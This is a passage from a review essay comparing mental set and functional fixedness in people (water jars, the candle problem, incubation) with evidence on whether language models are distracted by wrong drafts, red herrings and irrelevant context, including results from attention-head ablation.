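Something similar happens outside the laboratory. A 2014 strike on the London Underground closed some stations and forced many commuters to find another way to work. The economists Shaun Larcom, Ferdinand Rauch and Tim Willems found that about one in twenty of them kept to a new route after the strike ended. They had presumably been missing a better route that they could have tried any morning. The other commuters may have gone back because their old route was the best one, so the low figure does not mean the strike failed to break their habits.

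### Showing people the shortcut

Pope-Caldwell and Washburn tested whether people miss a shortcut because they don't see it, in which case pointing it out should be enough. Of the 67 American undergraduates who did Pope's task with mouse clicks, only seven went straight to the triangle in more than half of the trials where this shortcut was available.

In Pope-Caldwell and Washburn's task, eye tracking showed that students who kept clicking on the squares often looked at the triangle first, so they seem to have seen the alternative and not tried it. In the chess studies, by contrast, players spent little time looking at the board squares that mattered for the better solution. Pope-Caldwell and Washburn point out that the better move in chess is no more conspicuous than the familiar one, whereas the triangle was the only shape on the screen when the students made their choice.

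The students then watched a short video twice. For 34 of them, it showed someone using the shortcut, and for the other 33 it showed the familiar sequence.

| Video | Used the shortcut in most trials afterwards |
|---|---|
| Shortcut | 24 of 34 (71%) |
| Familiar sequence | 3 of 33 (9%) |

The difference is 61 points with a standard error of about 9, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But ten students saw the shortcut work and still almost never used it.

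Those ten may not have understood what they had seen. In a final questionnaire, only two of them mentioned that the triangle sometimes appeared early, compared with 14 of the 24 who had adopted the shortcut. None of the students' answers suggested that they were avoiding the shortcut on purpose. Pope-Caldwell and Washburn suspect that years of school tests teach people to expect the method they learn at the start to remain the best, though their experiment did not test this.

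### Boxes, labels and parts

Presenting Duncker's boxes empty is also an intervention, because it hides their usual function as containers. This roughly doubled the success rate in Adamson's repetition of the experiment, but it prevents fixation and does not free someone who is already stuck.

Labels have a similar effect and help to explain it. Glucksberg and Weisberg (1966), in *Verbal behavior and problem solving*, gave people the candle problem with the names of objects written beside them. People found the solution more easily when the box had its own label than when only the tacks were labeled. The label separates the box from the tacks, but it doesn't hint that a box can be a shelf. If anything, the word "box" brings to mind a container. The result therefore supports the idea that some people never notice the box as a separate object.

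Sam Glucksberg and Joseph Danks found something similar in 1968 with a problem in which the blade of a screwdriver has to conduct electricity. As Preis describes, more people solved it when the blade and handle had separate labels than when one label covered the whole tool. People who think of a screwdriver as a single tool for turning screws may overlook that its blade is a strip of metal.

Making a problem more concrete is not enough to break a set. In 1950 the Luchinses replaced the printed numbers with real jars and real liquid, and the effect hardly weakened. They thought people had brought their attitudes to arithmetic into the experiment. Another likely reason is that real jars don't draw attention to anything people had overlooked on paper.

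Tony McCaffrey's generic-parts technique lets solvers do for themselves what the labels did. They divide each object into parts, then ask whether each part has smaller parts and whether their description of it implies a use. If the description implies a use, they describe the part by its material and shape instead. A candle, for example, consists of wax and a wick. "Wick" implies burning, so the solver calls it a string. "String" still suggests tying, so the solver can go further and call it a bundle of long fibres.

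MindBlog's *Innovation relies on the obscure* (2012) describes a puzzle in which the solver has to fasten two heavy steel rings together with only a long candle, a match and a two-inch steel cube. Melted wax is too weak to hold the rings. The solution is to scrape the wax off against the edge of the cube and tie the rings together with the wick. People easily work out the scraping once they notice that the wick is a string.

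People whom McCaffrey trained in the technique solved 67% more problems than a control group, according to the abstract of his paper, *Innovation Relies on the Obscure*. This is a relative gain, which on the eight problems mentioned in the Association for Psychological Science's *Stumped by a Problem?* could mean an average of five solved instead of three. The result comes from one study by the technique's inventor. The training may have worked partly as a warning, since it tells people that the answer lies in something they have overlooked.

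McCaffrey's technique might matter less outside such puzzles, since Munoz-Rubke et al. found functional fixedness only in simple puzzles. They also looked for traits that protect people from it. Motor skill and a good intuitive grasp of physics helped, but creativity made no difference. The physics result fits McCaffrey's emphasis on what things are made of, but it also suggests that people with a weaker grasp of physics would gain less from his questions.

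### Breaks

Many people believe a hard problem becomes easier after a break. Psychologists call this effect incubation, and they disagree more about its cause than about whether it happens.

Steven Smith and Steven Blankenship tested one explanation in 1991 by causing the fixation themselves. They used puzzles in which people look for one word that goes with three others, as "salt" goes with "lick", "mines" and "sprinkle". Some people also saw misleading words, such as "tongue" beside "lick", which made the puzzles harder. A break helped the people who had seen the misleading words but did little for the others.

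Smith and Blankenship found a similar result in 1989 with picture-word puzzles such as "you just me", which stands for "just between you and me". The groups that improved most after a break had also forgotten more of the misleading clues.

On this view, a break works because people forget the wrong answer. One can describe this as a competition in which the chance of thinking of the right answer is

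R / (R + W),

where R is how easily the right answer comes to mind and W is how easily the wrong one does. Suppose a misleading clue has just raised W to 8 while R is 2. The right answer then wins 20% of the time. If W falls to 2 during a break and R stays the same, the chance rises to 50%. But if both fall by half, the chance stays at 20%. The explanation therefore needs the wrong answer to fade faster than the right one. This is plausible when the wrong answer comes from a clue that people saw minutes ago and the right answer is a word they have known for years. It is less plausible for a chess player who has known the smothered mate for decades.

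A rival explanation is that people keep working on the problem unconsciously. Gilhooly (2016), in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, supports this with experiments in which the break starts as soon as people hear the problem. The break still helps, even though people have had no time to get stuck and so should have no wrong answer to forget. People might instead be thinking about the problem consciously during the break, but then they should do worse at whatever task fills it, and Gilhooly's studies of this competition between tasks favoured unconscious work.

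Gilhooly's own studies mostly used a task in which people list unusual uses for an everyday object. This is not a good test of what breaks a set, because there is no single right answer for a familiar idea to block. Yuan and Shen (2016), in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, accept unconscious work as an important explanation for open-ended tasks like this, but argue that a second explanation is also needed. *Creativity*, a 2014 review, adds two simpler explanations: people come back rested, or they happen to see something during the break that reminds them of the answer.

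The best overall evidence on taking a break from a problem is a meta-analysis by Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod, *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (2009). Across 117 studies, taking a break improved performance by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, so a typical person who took a break would do better than about 62% of people who did not. Some studies found no effect. Open-ended tasks benefited more than puzzles that need a sudden insight, so the average probably overstates how much a break helps someone with a mental set.

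Sio and Ormerod's other results do not all favour one explanation:

- Breaks helped more when people had worked on the problem for longer beforehand. Both explanations can account for this, because longer work gives people more wrong ideas to forget and also more material for unconscious work.
- Demanding tasks during the break reduced the benefit. This counts against simple forgetting, since a demanding task ought to drive out the wrong answer better than an easy one. It fits unconscious work if that work needs some of the same mental resources.
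- On word puzzles, an easy task during the break helped more than rest did. This counts against secret conscious thinking, which should be easiest at rest. It fits forgetting, because people at rest can keep repeating the wrong answer to themselves.

*The Eyes as a Mirror of the Unconscious* describes a later comparison of break tasks in which the best one needed attention but left some mental resources free. The paper interprets this to mean that people carry on a hidden, goal-directed search during the break. But an easy task would also keep people from going over the wrong answer, so forgetting could also explain the result. For problems where a wrong idea is the obstacle, forgetting is still the better-supported explanation because of Smith and Blankenship's experiments.

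A variant of the forgetting view holds that people tie the wrong answer to the setting where they learned it, so a change of setting could help even without a long break. *Overcoming the Mental Set Effect in Programming Problem Solving* (2023) tested this on programmers, who did two rounds of four tasks. They could solve each task with habitual code or with better but less familiar code. Between the rounds, the researchers changed the colours of some programmers' code editor and told some of these programmers to forget the earlier tasks. Neither treatment overcame the mental set. However, new colours are a small change, and the programmers' habits came from years of work rather than from the previous half hour.

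### Practice and rewards

Crooks and McNeil's students were more flexible when they had practised less. This does not show that varied practice helps, because everyone who practised repeated the same method.

The better evidence for varied practice comes from Zhe Chen and Lei Mo, who in 2004 gave people practice problems modelled on Luchins's jars. Practising on problems with different procedures, quantities and stories helped people form a more general idea of the solution, which they could then apply to new problems. That is not quite the same as noticing that a shortcut has appeared. Luchins also saw stronger sets in children taking remedial arithmetic, where teachers relied heavily on rote practice, but those children probably differed in other ways too.

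Barry Anderson and William Johnson reported in 1966 that the Einstellung effect and functional fixedness fade at different rates and respond differently to how practice is spaced. A break or practice schedule that weakens the set in the jar problems may therefore not help with the candle problem.

Rewards can slow problem solving. In 1962 Glucksberg offered some people money for solving the candle problem quickly. They took about three and a half minutes longer on average than people who weren't offered money when the boxes were full, but were faster when the boxes were empty.

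Glucksberg explained this with a theory that stronger motivation strengthens whatever response is already dominant. When the boxes are full, the dominant idea is that a box is a container, so motivation makes it harder to think of using one as a shelf. When the boxes are empty, no wrong idea is as strong, and motivation speeds people up. A later experiment with a different functional-fixedness problem partly supported this explanation. High motivation hurt performance when a wrong response competed strongly with the right one, but did not affect fixation when the competition was weak.

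These results are hard to explain if people stay with a familiar idea to save effort, since money gives them a reason to make the effort. But Glucksberg paid for speed, so the people offered money were also under time pressure. A reward for finding the best solution, with no time limit, might have a different effect.

### The interventions in order

The table ranks the interventions by how good the evidence is that they help, not by how much they help. It omits thinking aloud, real jars and new editor colours because none of them clearly helped.

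| Rank | Intervention | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate an object from its usual function | Duncker's empty boxes, Adamson's larger repetition, and two experiments with labels | Prevents fixation more than it cures it, and may matter only in simple puzzles |
| 2 | Make the old method fail | All 23 chess players who had missed the shorter win found it, and many students recovered on the jar problems | Recovery was weak after long practice, and the jar experiment had no comparison group |
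| 3 | Take a break | A meta-analysis of 117 studies | A small average benefit, which varies with the problem and with what people do during the break |
| 4 | Demonstrate the better method | 71% adopted the shortcut, against 9% of the control group | One study, and it gives the answer away |
| 5 | Remove time pressure and threats | Luchins, Rokeach and several experiments from 1950 | Old studies, which mostly show that pressure does harm |
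| 6 | Warn people or encourage them to explore | "Don't be blind" and "Don't be afraid to try new things" | Many people still miss the better method |
| 7 | Practise less, or vary the practice | Crooks and McNeil on amount, Chen and Mo on variety | Small groups in the first, and a different measure of success in the second |
| 8 | Avoid rewards for speed | Glucksberg's candle experiment and one later study | Hard to separate from time pressure |
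| 9 | Describe parts without naming a use | McCaffrey's trained group solved 67% more problems | One study, by the technique's inventor |

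## The view that models form a set from earlier examples and attempts

A language model given several worked examples, or a failed attempt at the same problem, might reuse the method in its next solution, much as Luchins's participants reused theirs from one jar problem to another. If so, its new solutions should resemble the earlier ones, and it should miss answers that it finds without them. The best evidence for both predictions comes from giving models failed attempts.

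### Wrong drafts in the context

Cheng and colleagues measured contextual drag in 11 reasoning models on eight tasks: four sets of competition maths problems, two multiple-choice knowledge tests, a test of reasoning about code, and the arithmetic puzzle Game of 24. When the context included a wrong draft, the prompt told the model to check it step by step, say whether it was correct, and then write a full solution.

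The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the AIME 2024 maths problems. The last column comes from a separate run in which the prompt included a wrong draft but no instruction to check it.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | One wrong draft, no request to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8 | 98.8 | 95.0 | Not reported |
| GPT-5 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 | Not reported |
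| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 63.1 | 66.9 |
| Nemotron-7B | 67.5 | 53.1 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 30.0 | 43.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 21.3 | 41.3 |

One wrong draft lowered the scores of the open-weight models in the table by 14 to 34 points. Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.75%, and GPT-5's score barely changed. Stronger models may resist wrong drafts, but these drafts came from weaker models, so the mistakes may have been easy for Gemini and GPT-5 to spot. A fairer test would give them their own failed attempts.

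Cheng and colleagues report margins of error for these scores, mostly one or two points, that look too small for ten problems with 16 runs each. But chance can't plausibly explain a 34-point drop, and similar drops appear on the larger tasks. On the Game of 24, which had 653 problems, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 76% to 33% after one wrong draft.

A few weak models did slightly better with wrong drafts. On one of the other maths datasets, a small Llama model scored 5% with no draft, 7% with one and 10% with two. A wrong draft from a stronger model may contain useful steps that a weak model would not have found.

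GPT-OSS-20B, which had the largest drop, lost 34 points when it had to check the draft but only 11 when it did not (see the last column of the table). About two thirds of its drop therefore depends on the request to check, perhaps because the model does less fresh work after a long check. The prompt without a draft also lacked this request, so the comparison changes both the draft and the instructions. A useful control would ask the model to check a draft for a different problem. The Nemotron and Qwen models lost about as much with the request as without it, so their results are better evidence that the draft itself does harm.

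Given the drafts, models usually found the right answer less often but could still find it. With no draft, Nemotron-32B solved every AIME 2024 problem at least once in five tries, and with one wrong draft it still solved 94% of them. GPT-OSS-20B fell much further on the same measure, from 83% to 40%.

Models generally did worse when given more wrong drafts, just as people did worse after more practice in Crooks and McNeil's jar experiment. On the Game of 24, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 78% with no draft to 43% with one wrong draft and 25% with two. The effect also builds up when a model works from its own attempts. When Cheng and colleagues repeatedly gave GPT-OSS-20B its previous answer as the new draft, right or wrong, its accuracy gradually declined. Taking a majority vote over independent attempts steadily improved accuracy.

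In the jar problems, Luchins's participants kept using a method that had worked, whereas these models return to one that has failed. Smith and Blankenship's word puzzles, in which people saw misleading words beside the clues, are a closer match. Cheng and colleagues compare contextual drag to anchoring, in which information keeps influencing people's judgements even after they learn it is worthless.

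### What the new solution inherits

A draft might lower a model's accuracy by confusing it, so lower accuracy does not show that the model has picked up the draft's approach. Cheng and colleagues therefore used the Game of 24 to measure how similar the new solution is to the draft. In this game, the solver gets four whole numbers and has to make 24, using each number once.

Suppose the numbers are 3, 4, 6 and 8, and a wrong draft offers (8 + 4) × (6 − 3), which makes 36. Two correct solutions are (8 + 4) × (6 ÷ 3) and (3 × 4) × (8 − 6). Each expression has a tree, with the numbers at the bottom and an operation wherever two branches meet:

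```
   Wrong draft       Solution 1        Solution 2

        ×                 ×                 ×
      /   \             /   \             /   \
     +     −           +     ÷           ×     −
    / \   / \         / \   / \         / \   / \
   8   4 6   3       8   4 6   3       3   4 8   6
```

The tree edit distance between two trees is the smallest number of nodes you must add, remove or relabel to turn one into the other. Solution 1 is at distance 1 from the draft because it only changes the minus sign to a division sign. Solution 2 is at distance 4 because it changes the plus sign and three of the numbers. Both solutions are correct, but a model that builds on the draft should produce solutions like the first more often.

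Cheng and colleagues measured how far each draft was from solutions that a model wrote with the draft in its context and from solutions that it wrote without a draft. The solutions were closer to the draft when the model had the draft in its context. The comparison is needed because a wrong draft may resemble the right answer, so a model could write a similar solution without it.

The average distance would also fall if a model sometimes returned the draft unchanged, so the researchers looked only at runs in which the model had correctly declared the draft wrong. The new solutions were still generally closer to the draft. Most were also correct, so they could not be copies of the wrong drafts. This is good evidence that models carry over part of the draft's structure. The original prompt said that they could reuse sound ideas from the draft, but the gap remained when the researchers removed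 that sentence.

The standard algorithm for this distance counts 8 + 4 and 4 + 8 as different trees, and Cheng and colleagues do not describe putting equivalent expressions into the same order. Some of the similarity could therefore come from the model writing the numbers in the same order as the draft, which is closer to copying than to adopting a method.

Inherited structure also seems to do little harm on this puzzle. The next table compares accuracy in all runs with one wrong draft to accuracy in those where the model declared the draft wrong.

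| Model, Game of 24 | No draft | One wrong draft, all runs | Runs that rejected the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77% | 57% | 81% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78% | 42% | 79% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80% | 57% | 76% |
| Nemotron-7B | 75% | 46% | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78% | 43% | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 33% | 75% |

Models that rejected the draft did almost as well as models that were never given one, although their solutions still resembled it. Most of the lost accuracy must therefore come from runs in which the model failed to reject a wrong draft, which is a failure of checking rather than a mental set. The accuracy in the last column is probably somewhat inflated, since models may reject drafts more often on easier problems.

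Competition maths gives better evidence of a harmful set, at least in one model. On AIME 2024, GPT-OSS-20B got 28% right after rejecting the draft, compared with 52% without a draft. But Nemotron-7B got 76% right after rejecting the draft and 68% without one, possibly because it learned from the mistake it found. Labelling the draft as wrong in the prompt did not reliably restore accuracy.

### Red herrings and changes of task

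Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues (2023) borrowed more directly from psychology in *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings*, which used puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*. Contestants sort sixteen words into four groups of four, and the puzzle-setters include words that seem to belong together but don't. In one puzzle, Churchill, Marx and Castro suggest a group of historical figures, but there is no such group.

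People solved 285 of the 494 test puzzles, while GPT-4 solved at most seven. The researchers then swapped groups between puzzles, which kept the same groups of words but broke up most of the deliberate traps. When GPT-4 was given five solved examples in the prompt, this change raised its number of correct groups from 269 to 655 out of 1,976. Since the groups had not changed, GPT-4 must have been able to recognize many of the connections it missed in the original puzzles.

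The paper describes this as a test of the Einstellung effect, but it measures competition between associations, because the misleading words are part of the puzzle and the model has not practised anything. A third version, with simple word groups and no red herrings, produced a result closer to a mental set. GPT-4 solved 471 of these puzzles with no solved examples and only 279 with three. The examples might have led it to look for obscure connections, but GPT-3.5 improved with examples, and the paper does not analyse the errors. All these scores come from model versions released in March 2023, so they do not show how current models handle such puzzles.

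Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, tested whether one task disrupts the next. They started a conversation with six correctly answered questions of one kind, such as requests to summarise news, and then asked a question of another kind. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy on abstract algebra questions, relative to having no earlier conversation.

| Model | After news summaries | After film-review ratings |
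|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −10 ± 11 | +2 ± 4 |
| GPT-4 | −8 ± 5 | −9 ± 3 |
| Llama-2-7B | −19 ± 1 | −13 ± 5 |
| Mistral-7B | −23 ± 7 | +12 ± 6 |

The earlier task clearly matters, but not in a consistent direction. When the film-review ratings came last, the changes were mostly under 3%.

Gupta and colleagues also measured how much the conversation changes a model's confidence in the answer that it would have given without it. If r is that answer, q the question and h the earlier conversation, their measure is the average of

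log [P(r | q) / P(r | q, h)].

A value of zero means that the conversation makes no difference, and a positive value means that it makes the original answer less likely. The value can be high even when accuracy barely falls. Llama-2's highest value in these tests, 31.5, came when the earlier questions were also about algebra, but its accuracy fell by only 1%. The measure depends on the exact wording of the whole answer, so it can be large when a model gives the same answer in different words.

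A mental set should matter most when the new problem looks like the old ones, because otherwise the old method doesn't seem to apply. A method for summarising news stories, for example, can't be used to solve an algebra problem. The researchers looked for a link between the size of the disruption and how different the two tasks were, and found only a weak one. Their results are better described as interference from unrelated text than as a mental set.

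### Rules that change without warning

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test is a standard measure of how easily people give up a rule. The participant sorts cards by colour, shape or number, and has to work out the rule from being told whether each choice is right or wrong. After a while the rule changes without warning. People who continue to sort by the old rule make perseverative errors, which are a direct sign of a mental set.

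De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave this test to eight models in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*. The models sorted far fewer cards correctly than people do, but rarely stuck to the old rule.

| | Correct | Errors from the old rule | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adults | 77% | 12% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 31% | 4% | 65% |
| Qwen2-72B | 32% | 8% | 60% |
| Qwen2-72B, with advice on strategy | 48% | 6% | 47% |

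More than half of people's errors came from applying the old rule, compared with about 6% of Llama's. A participant has to learn a rule before getting stuck on it, and the models mostly failed to learn any. Low scores on this test are therefore not evidence that models form a mental set, or that they don't.

de Langis and colleagues also used the flanker task, in which the participant responds to the middle letter of a row and ignores the letters on either side. When the outer letters called for a different response, models were right only 40–60% of the time, compared with more than 90% for people. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason at length got 91%, up from 47%. This task involves no practised method, so it tests resistance to competing material. The same models did better than people on most tests of working memory, so they had not simply lost track of the instructions. All of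 them were fairly small, and the strongest current models may do much better.

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, adapted the idea to newer models working as agents, which act by calling software tools. The agent had to schedule meetings using three groups of tools that did the same thing under different names. Only one group worked at any time, and the others returned a bare failure message. Group A worked for the first 15 requests and group B for the next 25. Each run then split into three copies. B kept working in the first copy, A replaced B in the second, and group C, which had never worked before, replaced B in the third.

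The table gives the percentage of requests that the agent completed over the next 25.

| Model | B continues to work | Switch back to A | Switch to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

This is the closest published counterpart to an extinction problem, because the practised method stops working and another simple one is available. The copies in which nothing changes are a good control because they share the same history up to the split. Compared with that control, the switch to C lowered GPT-5.5's score by only 11 points and each of the other models' scores by between 28 and 41.

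The failures could still have another cause. A solver can work out the short method for the jar problems from the numbers, but the agent can learn which tools work only by trying them. It may also have seen C fail several times in the first 40 requests, so avoiding C at first is reasonable, though less so after A and B have both failed repeatedly. Ye points out that going back to the old tools shows persistence only if the agent had settled on them before the change. DeepSeek often chose one group early and stayed with it throughout, whether or not it worked. That is a failure to explore, which could happen without any earlier successful practice.

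### Sums with a shortcut

Haq and colleagues ran what is still the most direct test of a mental set in models, using sums from Marci DeCaro's 2016 study of mental set in mathematics. They call the sums without a shortcut "complex". They also tried the reverse order, with the shortcut sums first.

Besides the small number of problems, the study has a more basic fault. Three of the twelve answers that it prints as correct are wrong:

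| Sum | Kind | Printed answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 + 3 + 9 = 13 + ? | Complex | 11 | 14 |
| 9 + 7 + 6 = ? + 6 | Shortcut | 15 | 16 |
| 14 + 5 + 3 = ? + 3 | Shortcut | 15 | 19 |

A solver that made no mistakes would match five of the six printed answers to the complex sums, for a score of 0.83, and four of the six for the shortcut sums, which the paper would print as 0.66. These are the highest scores that any model achieved under any condition, which strongly suggests that the researchers marked the models' work against the faulty answers.

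All three models scored 0.83 on the complex sums and 0.66 on the shortcut sums when they reasoned step by step and had seen the other kind of sum first. They had probably solved every sum. GPT-4o got the same scores without seeing the other kind first, so its accuracy could not show any benefit from the earlier sums.

The faulty answers also explain the paper's finding that GPT-4o and the larger Llama model did better on complex sums than on shortcut sums. Only five complex sums and four shortcut sums could be marked right, so GPT-4o's scores of 0.83 and 0.66 are both perfect. Without earlier sums, the Llama model scored 0.66 and 0.5, or four of those five complex sums and three of those four shortcut sums.

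Accuracy could not reveal a mental set because the shortcut sums are critical problems, which both the practised method and the shortcut solve correctly. The only measure of method was the number of steps. Correct solutions took three steps when Haq and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning and one when they did not, whichever sums came first. The study therefore found no evidence of a mental set, but it was too small and its measure too coarse to rule one out.

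### Whether other solutions remain within reach

Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, tested six open-weight models much as the chess researchers tested players, by ruling out the solver's preferred solution. In their main puzzles, the solver must match five items with five values, using facts such as "item 1 does not have value 2". Each puzzle has two, four or six valid solutions, and the prompt says that any of them will do.

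On puzzles with six solutions, models strongly favoured one, which made up roughly 54–73% of a model's valid answers. If the model chose at random, the most common solution would make up about 26%. In the three models studied most closely, the least common solution appeared in only 4–10% of answers, but the same models found it 95–100% of the time when extra facts ruled out all the others. The extra facts make the puzzle easier, but the models could clearly still produce the rarer solutions.

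The researchers also left an earlier answer in the conversation and asked again. One model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo, then gave that answer 15 to 33 points more often. Its success in finding the other solutions when the facts required them changed by less than one point. This is some of the clearest evidence that an earlier attempt makes a model more likely to repeat itself, but it also shows that the effect can be limited, because the model could still find the other solutions. This is not an Einstellung effect, because all the solutions were equally good and repeating one did not make the answer worse.

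Most of the preference for one solution did not come from earlier attempts. Different models often favoured the same solution, and Hou and Tang could often predict it by imagining a simple search that starts with the item that has the fewest possible values, tries those values in the order the prompt lists them, and stops at the first complete solution. When the researchers reversed the order of the values, the share of answers matching the newly predicted solution rose by 42 to 49 percentage points in the three main models. They do not claim that models carry out this search, but the pattern resembles the chess players' habit of stopping soon after finding one good solution, and it appears without prior practice.

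Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows Another Way*, grouped solutions from Qwen2.5 models by the models' internal activity and identified five general strategies that a prompt could reliably bring out. On any one problem, a model usually relied on a single strategy. When all its first attempts failed, the researchers gave it more attempts. Using the best alternative strategy solved more of these problems than repeating the usual one or letting the model choose freely. If the researchers picked the best alternative after seeing the results, the comparison overstates the benefit of switching, because any of several strategies could have come out best.

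Nothing in the context has blocked a solution here, even though it looks that way, so the preference must come from the model's training and the problem itself.

The study found that worked examples of a strategy moved a model towards that strategy, but a plain instruction to use it had 88% as much effect. A model may therefore treat worked examples as a request to use the same strategy, as some of Luchins's participants apparently did with their practice problems.

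### What a water-jar test for models would need

No published study appears to have given language models a full version of Luchins's experiment, though one would be easy to build. It would need new problems, because his original numbers appear in many books and papers and models have probably learned the answers, but a short program can produce thousands.

The long method gives B − A − 2C. For the short method A − C to give the same amount, the jars must satisfy

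B − A − 2C = A − C, so B = 2A + C.

Luchins's critical problem with jars of 23, 49 and 3 fits this rule, since 2 × 23 + 3 = 49. Setting A = 31 and C = 4 makes a new critical problem, with B = 66 and a target of 27. Changing B to 80 and keeping the target at 27 turns it into an extinction problem, because the short method still gives 27 but the long one gives 41. For the practice problems, the program would choose jars for which only the long method works.

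One group of runs would start with practice problems solved by the long method. A control group would start with the same number of jar problems solved by various methods, so that both groups have contexts of similar length and content. A third group would have no practice. The number of practice problems should also vary, as it did in Crooks and McNeil's experiment. Some models should solve the practice problems themselves, as people did, because receiving a finished solution may have a different effect.

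The prompt should ask for the fewest pours. Otherwise, a model that copies the long method may only be following what appears to be an instruction to use it. The experimenter would record which method the model uses on the critical problems.

Strong models will probably solve every extinction problem. If they do, accuracy won't show whether they have a mental set, but the length of their reasoning might. A mental set slowed chess players even when they found the win, and a model with one might likewise try the long method before it finds the short one.

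The test also needs far more than six problems. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size δ between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

16 × p × (1 − p) / δ²

independent problems, where p is the typical success rate. For a difference of 10 points around a rate of 50%, that is 400 problems in each group.

A final change would test whether a model had learned the method or was copying earlier text. After practice problems in which B is always the largest jar, the experimenter could rename the jars so that A holds 66 units, B holds 31 and C holds 4, with a target of 27. A model that had learned the method would fill the largest jar, pour from it to fill the middle jar once and the smallest jar twice, and write A − B − 2C, while a model that was copying the earlier text would write B − A − 2C, which equals −43.

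## The view that distraction is copying and competition for attention

According to the second explanation of distraction, most failures resemble the copied formula in the renamed jar problem. Words become more likely to appear in the answer just because they are in the context, and unhelpful text takes up some of the limited attention weight that the model could have given to useful text. Neither process requires the model to have learned a way of solving problems.

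The problem about Maria's soap shows the appeal of this view, because nobody gave the model practice with a misleading method. One wrong answer, $960, is the $8 price times 12 times 10. The only ten in the problem is in the sentence about the neighbour's shampoo, so copying could explain the error. Another wrong answer, $96, is the price of twelve bars. It uses nothing from the shampoo sentence but doesn't account for each bar lasting two months, an omission that competition for attention could explain.

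### How a model weighs its context

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It turns every token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers, each of which adds something to them. After the last layer, it uses the final token's list to compute a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

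P(token i) = exp(logit of i) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens.

Raising one token's logit by 1, with the others unchanged, multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

Attention heads move information between tokens. Each layer has several heads, and each head scores how well the current token matches itself and every earlier token, by a measure that the model learned in training. The head turns these scores into weights with the same function:

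weight of token j = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens so far.

It then averages information from the tokens, using these weights. Since the weights add up to 1, a new token can gain weight only if the others lose some. The table uses invented scores for a head that helps the model find how long the soap lasts.

| Token | Score | Weight without the shampoo sentence | Weight with it |
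|---|---|---|---|
| "two" | 2 | 67% | 40% |
| "year" | 1 | 24% | 15% |
| "$8" | 0 | 9% | 5% |
| "ten" | 2 | – | 40% |

The score for "two" is the same in both cases, but its weight falls by more than a third.

Attention here is a number inside the model. It has little in common with the attention that psychologists measured by tracking chess players' eyes, so the shared word is not evidence that people and models get distracted in the same way.

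### Words that gain from appearing

The main evidence for copying is contextual entrainment. Niu and colleagues measured it in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters. They put a short text before a factual question and recorded how it changed the probabilities of the right answer and of a word from the text. The table gives averages for Llama-3.1-8B over 15 kinds of fact. Its example texts would come before a question about the colour of a mango's flesh.

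| Text before the question | Example | Word from the text | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact of the same kind | "On the inside, bananas are white" | 0.5% → 3% | 39% → 47% |
| Unrelated fact | "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" | 0.01% → 0.25% | 38% → 35% |
| One random word | "Promotion" | 0.03% → 0.35% | 38% → 34% |

The random word is the hardest case for the mental-set view to explain, because "Promotion" suggests no method and has nothing to do with mangoes, yet it became about ten times more likely as an answer. The right answer was still about a hundred times more likely than "Promotion", so this effect would rarely change what the model writes.

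False statements had a larger effect than true ones. When placed before a question about Greece, "Japan is in Africa" raised the logit of "Africa" by more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the logit of "Asia", so the effect depends partly on what the text means.

It also depends on the size of the model. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured the rise in a distractor's logit in seven models from the older Cerebras-GPT family. Between the smallest model, with 111 million parameters, and the largest, with 13 billion, the rise after a false statement fell from 9.7 to 2.3, while the rise after a random word grew from 0.8 to 2.0. Both trends roughly follow a power law,

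rise = a × (number of parameters)^b,

with b = −0.33 for false statements and 0.22 for random words. A model ten times larger would therefore feel about half the pull from a false statement and 1.6 times the pull from a random word. A second model family showed the same pattern.

In the largest Cerebras model, false statements had less influence than true ones of the same kind, the opposite of the Llama result, but the two studies use different false statements. Kukreja and colleagues put "The capital of Germany is Munich" before a question about Germany's capital, so the information needed to answer the question also shows that the statement is false. In the Llama study, a question about where Greece is can be paired with a false claim about Japan, which the answer doesn't contradict.

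### Switching off attention heads

If a few attention heads cause entrainment, switching them off should reduce it. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, too many to try every combination, so Niu and colleagues gave each head an on/off switch and used an optimisation procedure to set the switches while the rest of the model stayed fixed. The objective rewarded a wider gap between the logits of the right answer and the distractor, and penalised each head turned off.

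For questions about capital cities, it turned off 36 heads. On new questions, mentioning another city raised that city's logit from 8.75 to 12.99 with all heads on, but only from 7.87 to 8.01 with the 36 heads off. Accuracy on simple arithmetic, spelling and translation tasks fell by at most about three points. Turning the heads off gives good evidence that they help cause the effect, whereas observing that they are active when the model copies would not show this.

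It does not show that entrainment caused wrong answers. In the test on capitals, the model's top choice was the right answer with or without the distractor, whether the heads were on or off.

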